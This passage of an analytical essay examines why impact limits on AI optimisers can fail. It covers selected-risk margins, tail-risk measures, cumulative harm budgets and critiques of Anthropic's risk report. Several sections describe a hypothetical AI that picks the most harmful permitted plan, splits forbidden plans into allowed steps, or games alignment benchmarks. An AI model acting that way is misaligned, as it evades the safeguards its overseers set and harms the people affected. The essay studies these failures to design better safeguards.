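Their proof uses a unit square. A decision is a point $(u, v)$, with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and the true and estimated constraints are

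$$h(u,v) = u + v - 1, \qquad \hat h(u,v) = v - 1.$$

The model leaves out $u$, so it underestimates $h$ by exactly $u$. In random decisions, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error in 90% of them. With this margin, the permitted decisions are those with $v \le 0.1$.

Suppose the optimiser minimises $\beta u - v$. Raising $v$ always lowers this objective, so the optimiser chooses the top edge of the permitted region, where $v = 0.1$. If $\beta$ is positive, it also makes $u$ as small as possible and returns $(0, 0.1)$, which is safe because $h = -0.9$. If $\beta$ is negative, it returns $(1, 0.1)$, which is unsafe because $h = 0.1$. The selected risk is therefore the probability that $\beta$ is negative, which can be anything from 0 to 100% while the coverage of random decisions stays at 90%.

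Widening the margin to 0.99 doesn't change the selected risk, because the optimiser then returns $(1, 0.01)$, which is still unsafe. Only a margin of 1, the model's largest error anywhere, removes the risk, and it forbids everything except the bottom edge of the square. The wider margin does reduce the crossing from 0.1 to 0.01, which helps somewhat if harm just past the catastrophe point is only slightly worse than harm just before it. The example also doesn't depend on a model that always errs in the same direction, since Thind and colleagues get the same result with one that is right on average.

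Designers might try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to random decisions that resemble the optimiser's. This standard technique fails when the estimated limit is an active constraint, because the optimiser's decisions then lie exactly on the edge of the permitted region. Under a mild condition on the errors, a random decision has zero probability of landing on that edge, so there are no matching random decisions to reweight.

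The experiments covered three simulated engineering problems: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant that must produce enough of its product, and the Hanoi water network, which must keep up the pressure at every junction. Each had 1,000 objectives in total, over five runs. The 90% margin made almost no difference to how often the optimiser's decision was unsafe:

| Problem | Unsafe with no margin | Unsafe with the 90% margin |
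|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In the same runs, the margin covered 89% to 94% of random decisions. In the water network, about half the decisions were unsafe even though the model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the training data.

A separate test on the reactor and the chemical plant measured how many of the optimiser's decisions the margin covered. Coverage was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs, and in the worst case a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered only 17% of the optimiser's decisions. To check whether the model was simply worse near the edge of the permitted region, the researchers also tested random decisions that were equally close to the edge. In almost every run the margin covered more of these, by 12 to 70 percentage points, which suggests that the optimiser's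 choice of decisions caused much of the loss of coverage.

These problems have only five or eight variables each, and the experiments count unsafe decisions without measuring how far past the limit they went. The results are good evidence that random testing can miss the problem, but designers can't use them to work out how large a margin an advanced AI would need.

### An illustration with many plans

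An invented example shows how a margin can become too small as an AI considers more plans. Suppose the line is at 100, the true catastrophe point is at 1,000, and every plan has a forecast harm of 100. The true harm is $100\,e^{Z}$, where $Z$ is drawn separately for each plan from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the error is lognormal. About two thirds of the plans cause harm between 37 and 272, and roughly one in 94 causes more than 1,000. Suppose also that the AI selects the plan with the greatest true harm because it gains most from that plan.

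| Number of plans | Average of the largest $Z$ | Typical true harm of the selected plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 470 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1,230 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2,560 | Over 99.9% |

The typical harm is $100\,e^{x}$, where $x$ is the value in the second column. A tenfold margin that is about 99% reliable for a single plan is more likely than not to fail at least once across 65 plans. If the designers have also set the catastrophe point three times too high, six plans are enough to make a failure more likely than not.

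The figures depend heavily on the size of the errors. The typical harm is only 350 among 100 plans when the log standard deviation is 0.5, but about 2,170 among just 10 plans when it is 2.

The assumption that the AI gains most from the most harmful plan is also extreme. If gains and log errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the typical harm from the plan it chooses out of 100 is again 350, and it takes hundreds of thousands of plans to reach 1,000. With no correlation, the typical harm stays at 100 however many plans there are.

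Real forecasts also tend to share errors, because similar plans rely on the same model. If half of the variance is common to all the plans, the typical harm among 100 falls to 590. The common part acts like a placement error, which may raise or lower the harm of every plan together. The forecasts here are right in the median but too low on average, since a few very harmful plans pull the average up to 165. If they were right on average, every harm figure would be about 40% lower, and it would take about 270 plans for the chance of catastrophe to reach one half.

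Heavier-tailed errors, which make extreme underestimates more common, have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance that a plan does more than $x$ times its forecast harm is $1/x^2$ when $x$ is large. The chance of a tenfold error is then 1%, almost the same as before, and the typical harm among 100 plans is also much the same, at about 1,340. But the typical harm rises to 4,220 among 1,000 plans and to 13,300 among 10,000, compared with 4,700 for lognormal errors. Designers who knew only how often tenfold errors occur couldn't tell which kind of error they faced.

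### Which remedies need a dangerous test

If random decisions are the wrong test, designers can test the ones the optimiser returns. Thind and colleagues propose a method for this called selected-risk calibration. Designers fix a margin, draw new objectives, let the optimiser choose a decision for each, and check every decision against the true constraint. They accept the margin only if so few decisions are unsafe that they can be confident the true rate of unsafe decisions is below a target. In the experiments the target was 12%, and a margin passed if at most 19 of 300 decisions were unsafe. The researchers rechecked 22 accepted margins on new objectives, and none had an unsafe rate above 5%. The eight rejected margins they rechecked had rates of 13% to 20%.

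They also used errors at returned decisions to learn where the margin should be wider. In 57 of 62 comparisons with methods that worsened the objective by the same amount, this correction had as few violations or fewer. At the largest budget, 7% to 10% of its decisions were still unsafe, compared with 33% to 44% for C-MICL, an earlier conformal method. On the water network, a few other methods did slightly better.

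A 12% risk is far too high for a catastrophe, and a lower target requires many more tests. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, designers would need about 30,000 decisions with no crossings. They would also need a way to recognise a crossing. Thind and colleagues treated a simulator's output as the truth, and the grid's designers could do the same if they had a simulator they trusted. But a simulator with the same errors as the forecasting model will pass dangerous plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, and the alternative is to carry out the plan and see whether a catastrophe follows. The certificate also covers only the optimiser and range of objectives tested, so a more capable AI would need new tests.

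Raising the limit slowly, as Turner advised, lets the designers do some of the testing at harmless levels. With the limit at 1, a plan that does ten times its forecast harm does 10 in damage, which the operators can notice and pay for. If the plans selected at limits of 1, 5 and 20 all do about as much damage as forecast, the designers have some evidence that the forecasts are accurate for the plans the optimiser picks, which they could not have got from random testing.

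Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, provide a more rigorous way to move cautiously from known behaviour. They start from a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe and limit how much more often a new policy $\pi$ may take each action:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} \le \beta.$$

At $\beta = 5$, the new policy is at most five times as likely as the old one to take any given action in the same situation, so its expected harm is at most five times as high. Data from the safe policy then help designers choose a $\beta$ that keeps expected harm below a set tolerance, without having to try an unsafe policy first.

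Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of every setting and choosing the most aggressive one that still looks safe, because this favours settings whose risk has been underestimated. Designers who raised a catastrophe line for as long as the results looked safe would themselves be subject to this optimiser's curse. Prinster and colleagues' method accepts a setting only if the more cautious settings it has checked also pass. Turner's rule also avoids the problem, because designers stop as soon as the agent is useful instead of continuing for as long as the results look safe.

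The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change, and the new policy can't take any action that the safe policy never takes. The method is therefore good for doing familiar things more aggressively but offers little help with a new kind of plan. Raising a limit on impact allows new plans, but early results may then be misleading. Damage on the grid might rise steadily as reserves fall, until one cold night the reserves are too small and the failure spreads. Anthropic lists a similar limitation of its risk assessment, which is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Turner's buffer between reasonable plans and catastrophes doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the measure giving every catastrophe a high score. The danger can also grow while the line stays where it is. In the invented example, the typical harm rises from 470 to 1,230 when the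 AI considers 100 plans instead of 10.

Designers can widen the margin without testing near the catastrophe point. To keep the chance of catastrophe at 1% in the invented example, they would need a margin of about 41-fold for 100 plans and 71-fold for 1,000. With the heavier-tailed errors, those margins rise to about 100-fold and 315-fold. For the grid, a 71-fold margin puts the line at 14, which leaves only the plan that shifts demand to off-peak hours. That plan saves $40 million, compared with $60 million from trimming maintenance, so the AI is still useful.

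Thind and colleagues tried widening the margin to cover 99% of random decisions. This was enough for one type of model, but the optimiser's results were 20% to 26% worse. For the other type, a neural network, coverage at the decisions the optimiser returned still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points. Designers can be sure that a margin is wide enough only if they have an upper limit on the error. That limit might come from outside the forecast. For instance, if the AI controlled only one small town's supply, no plan could do much damage, however badly the measure scored it.

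Designers can also reduce how strongly the optimiser pushes against the line. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a decision they knew to be safe, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs. A penalty on measured impact, like the one in Turner's proposal, is less reliable for this purpose. In the invented example, every plan has the same forecast harm, so the penalty would be the same for all of them and the AI would still choose the worst.

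### Doubts about measuring the distance to catastrophe

AI companies already have to judge how far their systems are from catastrophe, though they judge whole models rather than individual plans. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which its models might pursue goals nobody intended, as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks, after disclosing that it had missed a gap in a classifier for eleven months.

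METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

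The doubt about detection is the most relevant here, because if the methods would give a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence of a wide margin. The case for low risk then rests mostly on the limits of what the models can do, which are also hard to measure. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's assessment, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. Based on all the evidence it had, METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

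METR also estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move these estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is close to the typical error in the invented example, but it would affect all the models together, so picking the model with the best score wouldn't make the error larger.

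METR's later review of a different section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A defender of conservative lines could fairly reply that an early warning threshold is meant to leave a margin, so that a model can cross it without causing a catastrophe, but that margin is much less useful if the developer doesn't know how much of it is left.

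Better measurement may take a long time. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to take control away from people. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If it has, the scores will understate the danger for the same reason that harm forecasts do when an optimiser chooses the plan.

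## The objection that a permitted plan can still risk catastrophe

A permitted plan can carry tail risk, a small chance of an outcome far worse than the typical one, even if every probability and damage figure the AI uses is correct. In the grid example, the AI might have the exact probability of a severe cold spell and the exact damage a blackout would do during one, but it still couldn't predict whether the cold spell will come. How much tail risk is permitted depends on whether the designers defined the line in terms of actual harm, forecast harm or probability.

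### Plans that pass the wrong line

Suppose the AI can save money in three new ways, each of which usually does damage of 5.

| Plan | Chance of a bad outcome | Damage in that case | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay repairs | 8% | 1,100 | 92.6 |
| Sell the reserve fuel | 4% | 5,000 | 204.8 |
| Skip inspections | 6% | 101 | 10.8 |

If expected harm must stay under 100, the AI may delay repairs, even though this has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that harm must stay under 100 with at least 95% probability forbids that plan but allows the AI to sell the reserve fuel, which has a 4% chance of doing five times the damage at which catastrophe begins. The same rule forbids skipping inspections, because this has slightly more than a 5% chance of causing damage of 101, just over the limit.

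A line on actual harm would forbid all three plans and probably everything else too, since even a well-run grid has some tiny chance of a disastrous blackout. Herdegen, Khan and Munari make a similar point about financial companies in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024). A company that had to be certain of staying solvent would probably have to charge prohibitive prices, so regulators accept some risk of default.

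A line on expected harm does give some protection. Damage $H$ can't be negative, so for any level $c$,

$$\Pr(H \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{c}.$$

With the line at 100 and catastrophe at 1,000, the tenfold margin guarantees only that no permitted plan has more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. To reduce that limit to 1 in 10,000 by lowering the line, designers would have to set it at 0.1, which would forbid even shifting demand to off-peak hours.

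Developers use limits of this kind on language models. Safe RLHF, for example, uses human feedback to train a model to be helpful while keeping a measure of harmfulness under a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) points out that the limit typically applies to the expected value of this measure, so it guarantees nothing about the worst outcomes.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1994, JP Morgan released a measure called value at risk, which soon became the industry standard, according to Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*. The value at risk of a loss $X$ at level $p$ is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least $p$:

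$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(X) = \inf\{m : \Pr(X \le m) \ge p\}.$$

If a bank's value at risk at the 95% level is $10 million, the bank has at most a 5% chance of losing more than that. The figure doesn't show how much more it could lose. The 95% rule on the grid is in effect a value-at-risk limit.

Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst $1-p$ of cases:

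$$\mathrm{ES}_p(X) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_q(X)\,dq.$$

Under the plan to sell the reserve fuel, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which damage is 5,000 and another 1% in which it is 5, so the average damage across them is 4,001.

| Plan | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay repairs | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Sell the reserve fuel | 5 | 4,001 |
| Skip inspections | 101 | 101 |

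In 2012, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, considered replacing value at risk, citing its "inability to capture 'tail risk'", and later switched to expected shortfall. Some AI researchers have made a similar change. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, limits the expected shortfall of an agent's cost instead of the average cost.

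On the grid, if the expected shortfall of damage at the 95% level can't exceed 100, the chance of damage of 1,000 or more is at most 0.05 × 100/1,000, or 0.5%, compared with 10% under a line on expected damage. Under the line on expected damage, an optimiser chose a gamble that dropped all reserves one time in 21. Under the expected-shortfall limit, the best mixture of the original five plans drops all reserves about one time in 14,000 and otherwise trims maintenance and backup.

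### How a value-at-risk limit can make the worst losses larger

An optimiser under a value-at-risk limit can take protection away from the worst cases and use it elsewhere. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what an investor should do if the chance of ending up below some level of wealth can't exceed a set figure, such as 1%. The investor dislikes risk, trades continuously and can buy protection against any state of the market. Protection against the worst states, such as a deep crash, costs the most.

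The best strategy divides the possible states into three groups:

- In good states, the investor behaves much as they would without the limit.
- In moderately bad states, they buy enough protection to end up exactly at the required level.
- In the worst states, up to the permitted probability, they buy no extra protection.

The limit restricts only how often the investor falls below the required level, so the cheapest way to meet it is to leave the states that cost most to insure uninsured. The investor pays for protection in moderately bad states by accepting less wealth in all the others, including the worst ones. Large losses are therefore larger than they would have been with no limit. Shortly before the deadline, an investor near the boundary of the worst states may also hold more stock than an unrestricted investor, in the hope of getting back to the required level.

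The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose that 6% of weeks have storms and 4% have severe cold, and that the AI has a fixed number of repair crews. When it splits the crews between the two, a storm causes damage of 120 and a cold spell 1,500. A rule that damage must stay under 100 with 95% probability gives the AI a reason to move crews from cold spells to storms. Storm damage might then fall to 95 while cold-spell damage, already catastrophic, rises to 1,800. The chance of damage over 100 would fall from 10% to 4%, which satisfies the rule, but average weekly damage from bad weather would rise from about 67 to 78.

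In Basak and Shapiro's own calculations, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger under the value-at-risk limit than with no limit. Their proposed remedy, a limit on expected loss, leads an investor to buy partial protection in those states. In many realistic cases, this reduced losses there to between a half and a tenth of those under the value-at-risk limit. So the main problem with the value-at-risk limit was that it did nothing to reduce the worst losses, even though it was supposed to prevent disasters.

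The result also depends on whether market prices can jump suddenly. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* found that when they can, the investor moves closer to insuring against every bad state, which reduces the problem.

### When an expected-shortfall limit has no effect

Basak and Shapiro's investor bears their own losses, but a trader at a bank may not, because the worst that can happen to the trader is losing a job and a reputation, even if the bank collapses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, proved that an expected-shortfall limit can fail completely to restrain such a trader. The trader's maximum expected utility is the same with the limit as without it.

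The theorem has three main conditions:

- The trader is tail-risk-seeking, which means that for large losses $x$, their utility satisfies $u(x) > -c\,|x|^{\eta}$ for some $c > 0$ and some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. Anyone with limited liability qualifies, because their pain stops growing altogether.
- The market is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs at a known price.
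- The price of a dollar in the worst states, relative to their probability, rises without limit as the states get worse.

The proof uses a simple bet that nearly always yields a gain of $k_1$ but has a small probability $\alpha$ of a huge loss, $k_2$. Suppose $k_1$ is 100 and the average result in the worst 5% of cases must be at least −100. The table shows the largest loss that this limit permits at each probability, taking $u(x) = -\sqrt{|x|}$ for losses.

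| Chance of disaster | Result in a disaster | Average of the worst 5% | Expected pain to the trader | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −900 | −100 | 0.30 | 8,100 |
| 0.1% | −9,900 | −100 | 0.10 | 98,010 |
| 0.01% | −99,900 | −100 | 0.03 | 998,001 |

A rarer disaster can be proportionally larger and still meet the limit, and the trader cares about it less. The trader raises money by promising to pay out in the worst states. These promises sell for so much that making the disaster rarer and larger brings in more money, which pays for a larger gain the rest of the time.

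To fix this, Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting expected concave utility, which gives each extra unit of loss more weight than the last. For example, a risk manager could limit the average of $|x|^{\gamma}$ over losses, for some $\gamma$ greater than 1. With $\gamma = 2$, this is the expected squared loss in the table's last column. It rises about tenfold from one row to the next, so any fixed limit eventually forbids the bet. Armstrong and Brigo proved that in the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices, a trader whose utility has no upper bound can't push their expected utility towards infinity without making the risk manager's expected utility infinitely bad.

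This kind of limit also works well on the grid. If expected squared damage can't exceed 10,000 (the square of 100), the AI may skip inspections (about 640), but it may not delay repairs (about 97,000) or sell the reserve fuel (about a million). The limit guarantees that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, which is weaker than the 0.5% from expected shortfall. But the squared-damage limit is stricter about damage above 2,000, and the difference grows with the size of the disaster.

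The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to an AI that earns reward for savings and loses nothing for permitted damage, even though such an AI resembles a trader with limited liability. In the proof, the gain of 100 counts towards the average of the worst 5%, where it offsets part of the disaster. Herdegen and colleagues show that expected shortfall fails to detect some very large losses when gains can compensate for them, but detects them when the position contains only losses. Designers can therefore avoid much of the problem by scoring damage to outsiders separately and never subtracting the savings from it.

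*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), a follow-up to the theorem, attributes the problem to a property called positive homogeneity, which means that doubling every gain and loss doubles the measured risk. So a bet with a measured risk of zero still has a measured risk of zero when it is a million times larger.

The grid also offers fewer opportunities than a complete market. Selling the reserve fuel earns only the price of the fuel, however bad the resulting blackout might be. An AI that could sell insurance or trade in financial markets would be closer to the trader in the theorem. Armstrong and Brigo accept that real markets are not complete and expect the infinitely bad outcomes would in practice be "merely very bad". They still think anyone who relies on expected shortfall should explain which features of the real market make it work.

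Two later results support limits of this kind under other conditions. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, studied a company whose wealth can't fall below zero. If the limits are strict enough, both value at risk and their version of expected shortfall reduce the company's chance of default to the permitted level, but when it does default, nothing is left for its creditors. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) found that either measure can restrain a tail-risk-seeking trader if the risk manager applies the limit continually instead of once at the start, and if the limit is strict enough given how much the market rewards risk. For the grid, this suggests checking a plan's remaining risk both before approving it and while the AI carries it out.

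### How often harm that passes the line goes on to catastrophe

A defender might say that a wide margin deals with tail risk, because harm that gets past a line at 100 will usually stop well before 1,000. Whether it does depends on how quickly large outcomes become rarer. Under a power law, the chance that harm exceeds $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ when $x$ is large, where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. If the power law already holds at the line $\ell$, then

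$$\Pr(H > 10\ell \mid H > \ell) = \frac{(10\ell)^{-a}}{\ell^{-a}} = 10^{-a}.$$

Harm that passes the line has a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the line if $a = 1$, and a 1% chance if $a = 2$. These chances are the same wherever the line is. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates this property with an imaginary distribution of wealth. One person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 has more than $2 million, and one in 1,000 has more than $4 million. Each doubling of the wealth threshold divides the number of people above it by four, so $a$ is 2.

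Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of damage over 100. Its chance of catastrophe is then 0.5% if $a = 1$ and 0.05% if $a = 2$. The same margin would be far more effective with a thin tail. If damage beyond the line were exponentially distributed and exceeded the line by 100 on average, it would reach 1,000 in only about one of every 8,100 cases where it crossed the line. To do as well under a power law, the designers would need a margin of about 90-fold if $a = 2$ and about 8,100-fold if $a = 1$.

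When $a$ is greater than 1, the average harm after a crossing is $a/(a-1)$ times the line. That is 200 for $a = 2$ but 1,100 for $a = 1.1$, so in the second case the average crossing is a catastrophe. When $a$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and a limit on expected harm would forbid the plan however rarely it went wrong. A region has only so much to lose, so real damage is finite and a power law must break down somewhere. This helps only if it breaks down below the true catastrophe point.

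### Drawing the line on the probability of catastrophe

The obvious reply is that designers should limit the chance of catastrophe itself, for example by forbidding any plan with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage of 1,000 or more. This rule would stop the AI from delaying repairs or selling the reserve fuel, but would let it skip inspections. Like any limit on probability, it would still allow some chance of catastrophe.

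The rule is still a value-at-risk limit, with a higher confidence level and a larger loss. An optimiser may use the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer a catastrophe with damage of 1,000 to one with damage of 100,000. To address this second problem, Bignozzi and colleagues propose setting a maximum probability for every size of loss. On the grid, these limits might allow a 5% chance of damage over 100, a 0.01% chance of damage over 1,000 and a 0.0001% chance of damage over 10,000. They point out that neither value at risk nor expected shortfall controls all these probabilities in a bank, where profits can offset losses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* applies a similar idea to language models. It compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, and requires that the new model be no more likely to exceed any given cost.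 In its experiments, this made models more robust to safety violations, and they remained competitive on helpfulness.

Designers then have to estimate the probabilities, which is in one respect easier than estimating expected harm. A test either exceeds 1,000 or it doesn't, so one enormous outcome can't distort the count, though it can completely change an average. According to Taleb, estimating the average of a one-sided heavy-tailed quantity as accurately as 30 observations allow for a bell curve takes about 740 observations if $a$ is 1.5 and almost 1.9 million if $a$ is 1.25.

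But counting works only if there are catastrophes to count or, for a limit of 1 in 10,000, tens of thousands of trials without one. The alternative is to extrapolate from smaller accidents. Suppose the designers run 2,000 realistic simulations, 100 of which pass the line, and estimate from those 100 that $a$ is 2. The standard error is about $a/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The chance that a crossing becomes a catastrophe could then be from 0.4% to 2.5%. Even that range holds only if the pattern between 100 and the largest simulated accident continues up to 1,000.

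Taleb argues that people tend to make this mistake in one direction, because a heavy-tailed process can look thin-tailed for a long time, while a thin-tailed process will hardly ever produce an extreme event. A single crash can therefore show that a tail is heavy, as the crash of Argentina's stock market did on August 12, 2019, but years without one can't show that it is thin. Taleb allows an exception for people who understand the process very well. The grid's engineers might qualify, since they know how blackouts spread and what would stop them.

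AI systems have little history of failures to learn from. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar system without AI and adding a small probability of extreme failure:

$$F_{\text{AI}}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F(t) + \varepsilon\,F_Z(t).$$

Here $F$ is the borrowed distribution and $F_Z$ is a heavy-tailed one. Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and the shape of the heavy tail, and revise them once there is enough data. This is a sensible way to make assumptions explicit, but for catastrophes those assumptions determine nearly the whole answer. If extreme failures start at 100 and follow a power law with tail exponent $a$, and the borrowed distribution almost never reaches 1,000, the chance of catastrophe is about $\varepsilon \times 10^{-a}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, that is 1 in 1,000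 for $a = 1$ and 1 in 10,000 for $a = 2$. The plan meets the designers' limit only if the experts choose the thinner tail. Revising $\varepsilon$ downwards after a quiet year would be risky for the reason Taleb gives.

Designers also need to know whether failures happen together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three backup systems to fail at once, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If a severe cold spell that happens one time in 1,000 disables all three, the chance is about 1,000 times higher, even though each system still fails only 1% of the time. Perrier recommends modelling such connections explicitly, because a failure in one part of a process can spread to others and a single outside event can affect several parts.

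Finally, somebody has to decide how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose users can adjust its level of caution, defined by expected shortfall, without retraining it. The paper leaves open how they should choose the level, but notes that people usually follow regulations or compare the results of several values. For a catastrophe line, comparing values would at least show how much useful work would be lost under a stricter limit. On the grid, the designers could calculate the savings at limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and choose the strictest limit that still leaves a plan they are happy with.

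## The objection that permitted harms add up

A catastrophe line limits each plan separately, so an AI can stay under it every time and still cause a catastrophe. In the grid example, ten plans that each do damage of 100 together reach the true catastrophe point of 1,000, although the line allows all ten. An optimiser can also split a forbidden plan into steps that the line allows. Dropping all reserves at once does damage of 1,500, but dropping a sixteenth of them at a time does only about 94 per step.

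Small risks add up too. If each plan is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 independent plans at that limit carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### A budget for total damage

The natural answer is to limit the total as well. If the AI carries out plans $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a cumulative budget $B$ requires

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(p_k) \le B.$$

Splitting a plan no longer helps, because the pieces count towards the same total.

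Suppose the grid's AI chooses one plan a year for ten years and, for now, that nobody repairs any damage. With a line of 100 on each plan, it trims maintenance and backup every year. This saves $650 million and does damage of 980, and the eleventh year brings a catastrophe. With a budget of 100 for the whole decade, its best schedule shifts demand in eight years and trims maintenance in the other two. This saves $440 million and does damage of 76. The budget therefore keeps about two thirds of the savings and prevents more than nine tenths of the damage.

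Turner's 2018 proposal included a budget of this kind. The agent's allowance of $N$ paperclips' worth of impact had to cover a whole period, because otherwise the agent would start each new plan with a full allowance. Turner gave the example of a button that has a small impact each time and may or may not do what the agent wants. The agent would never plan to press it more than a few times, but if it kept being unlucky it would keep making new plans, and could go on pressing forever. Turner therefore carried the impact of past actions forward into the score of every plan except doing nothing. In simplified form, the score is

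$$u(p) - \frac{I_{\text{past}} + I(p)}{N I_1}.$$

Once past impact has used up the allowance, the agent does better by stopping. It can't restore the allowance by undoing what it did, because the measure counts changes in either direction as impact.

The record of past impact returns to zero at the end of each period. Turner suggested a period far longer than the agent's plans, such as 100 years. The length matters because a reset turns a limit on the total into a limit on the rate. If the grid's budget of 100 resets every year, the AI can again do 1,000 of damage in ten years. It can also do 100 of damage in the last week of December and another 100 in the first week of January. A rolling limit on any twelve consecutive months prevents this doubling but not the slow accumulation.

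### From a budget to a limit on each step

An AI with a budget for the decade could still spend nearly all of it in the first year. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget out by dividing what remains by the number of steps left. If the budget is $B$, the cost so far is $C_t$ and the task lasts $T$ steps, the limit on step $t$ is essentially

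$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}.$$

A safety controller checks each action before the AI carries it out, and replaces any action that would exceed the limit. On the grid, the limit in the first year is 10, so the AI shifts demand. That uses only 2 a year, so the limit rises. By the ninth year, 84 remains for two years, so the limit is 42 and the AI can trim maintenance. It trims maintenance again in the tenth year, which gives the best schedule described above.

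Tomashevskiy also tightens the limit when conditions look dangerous, for example in dense traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the controller cut an existing driving policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The method needs accurate forecasts of the harm each action would cause, and at least one action that meets the limit. On the grid, doing nothing always meets the limit, but a car on a motorway may have no such option.

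Some actions do little harm now but commit the agent to great harm later. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, allow an action only if some way of continuing from it would keep expected future harm within the remaining budget. Suppose the grid's budget has 50 left, and postponing a repair does no damage this year but makes damage of at least 60 unavoidable next year. Brahmanage and Kumar's rule forbids the delay, which a limit on this year's damage alone would permit.

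Brahmanage and Kumar point out that subtracting each harm from the budget works when outcomes are certain but fails when they are random. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of causing damage of 500 and otherwise causes none. Its expected damage is 50, which fits a budget of 100. Nine times out of ten, the AI still has the full 100 left and goes on to cause that much damage. Even if it does nothing more after a bad outcome, average total damage is 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140, which exceeds the budget. They therefore track a different quantity, chosen so that expected harm stays within the original budget. Because this only limits expected harm, it still permits a small chance of very large harm.

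### Many systems and one catastrophe point

Each of these budgets covers one agent for a fixed time. If ten companies in the same country each run a similar AI with a budget of 100, the AIs can together do damage of 1,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Successor systems can add more once the period ends. To keep the total safe, somebody has to divide one budget among all the systems that could contribute to the same catastrophe, including systems other developers haven't built yet.

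The developers also have an incentive to use more than their share, because each keeps the savings from its own AI while the damage falls on everybody. They might still hold back if they feared the catastrophe enough, an idea economists have tested in the laboratory.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Buying chips represents giving up profitable harm, and the required number represents the true catastrophe point. Before deciding, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

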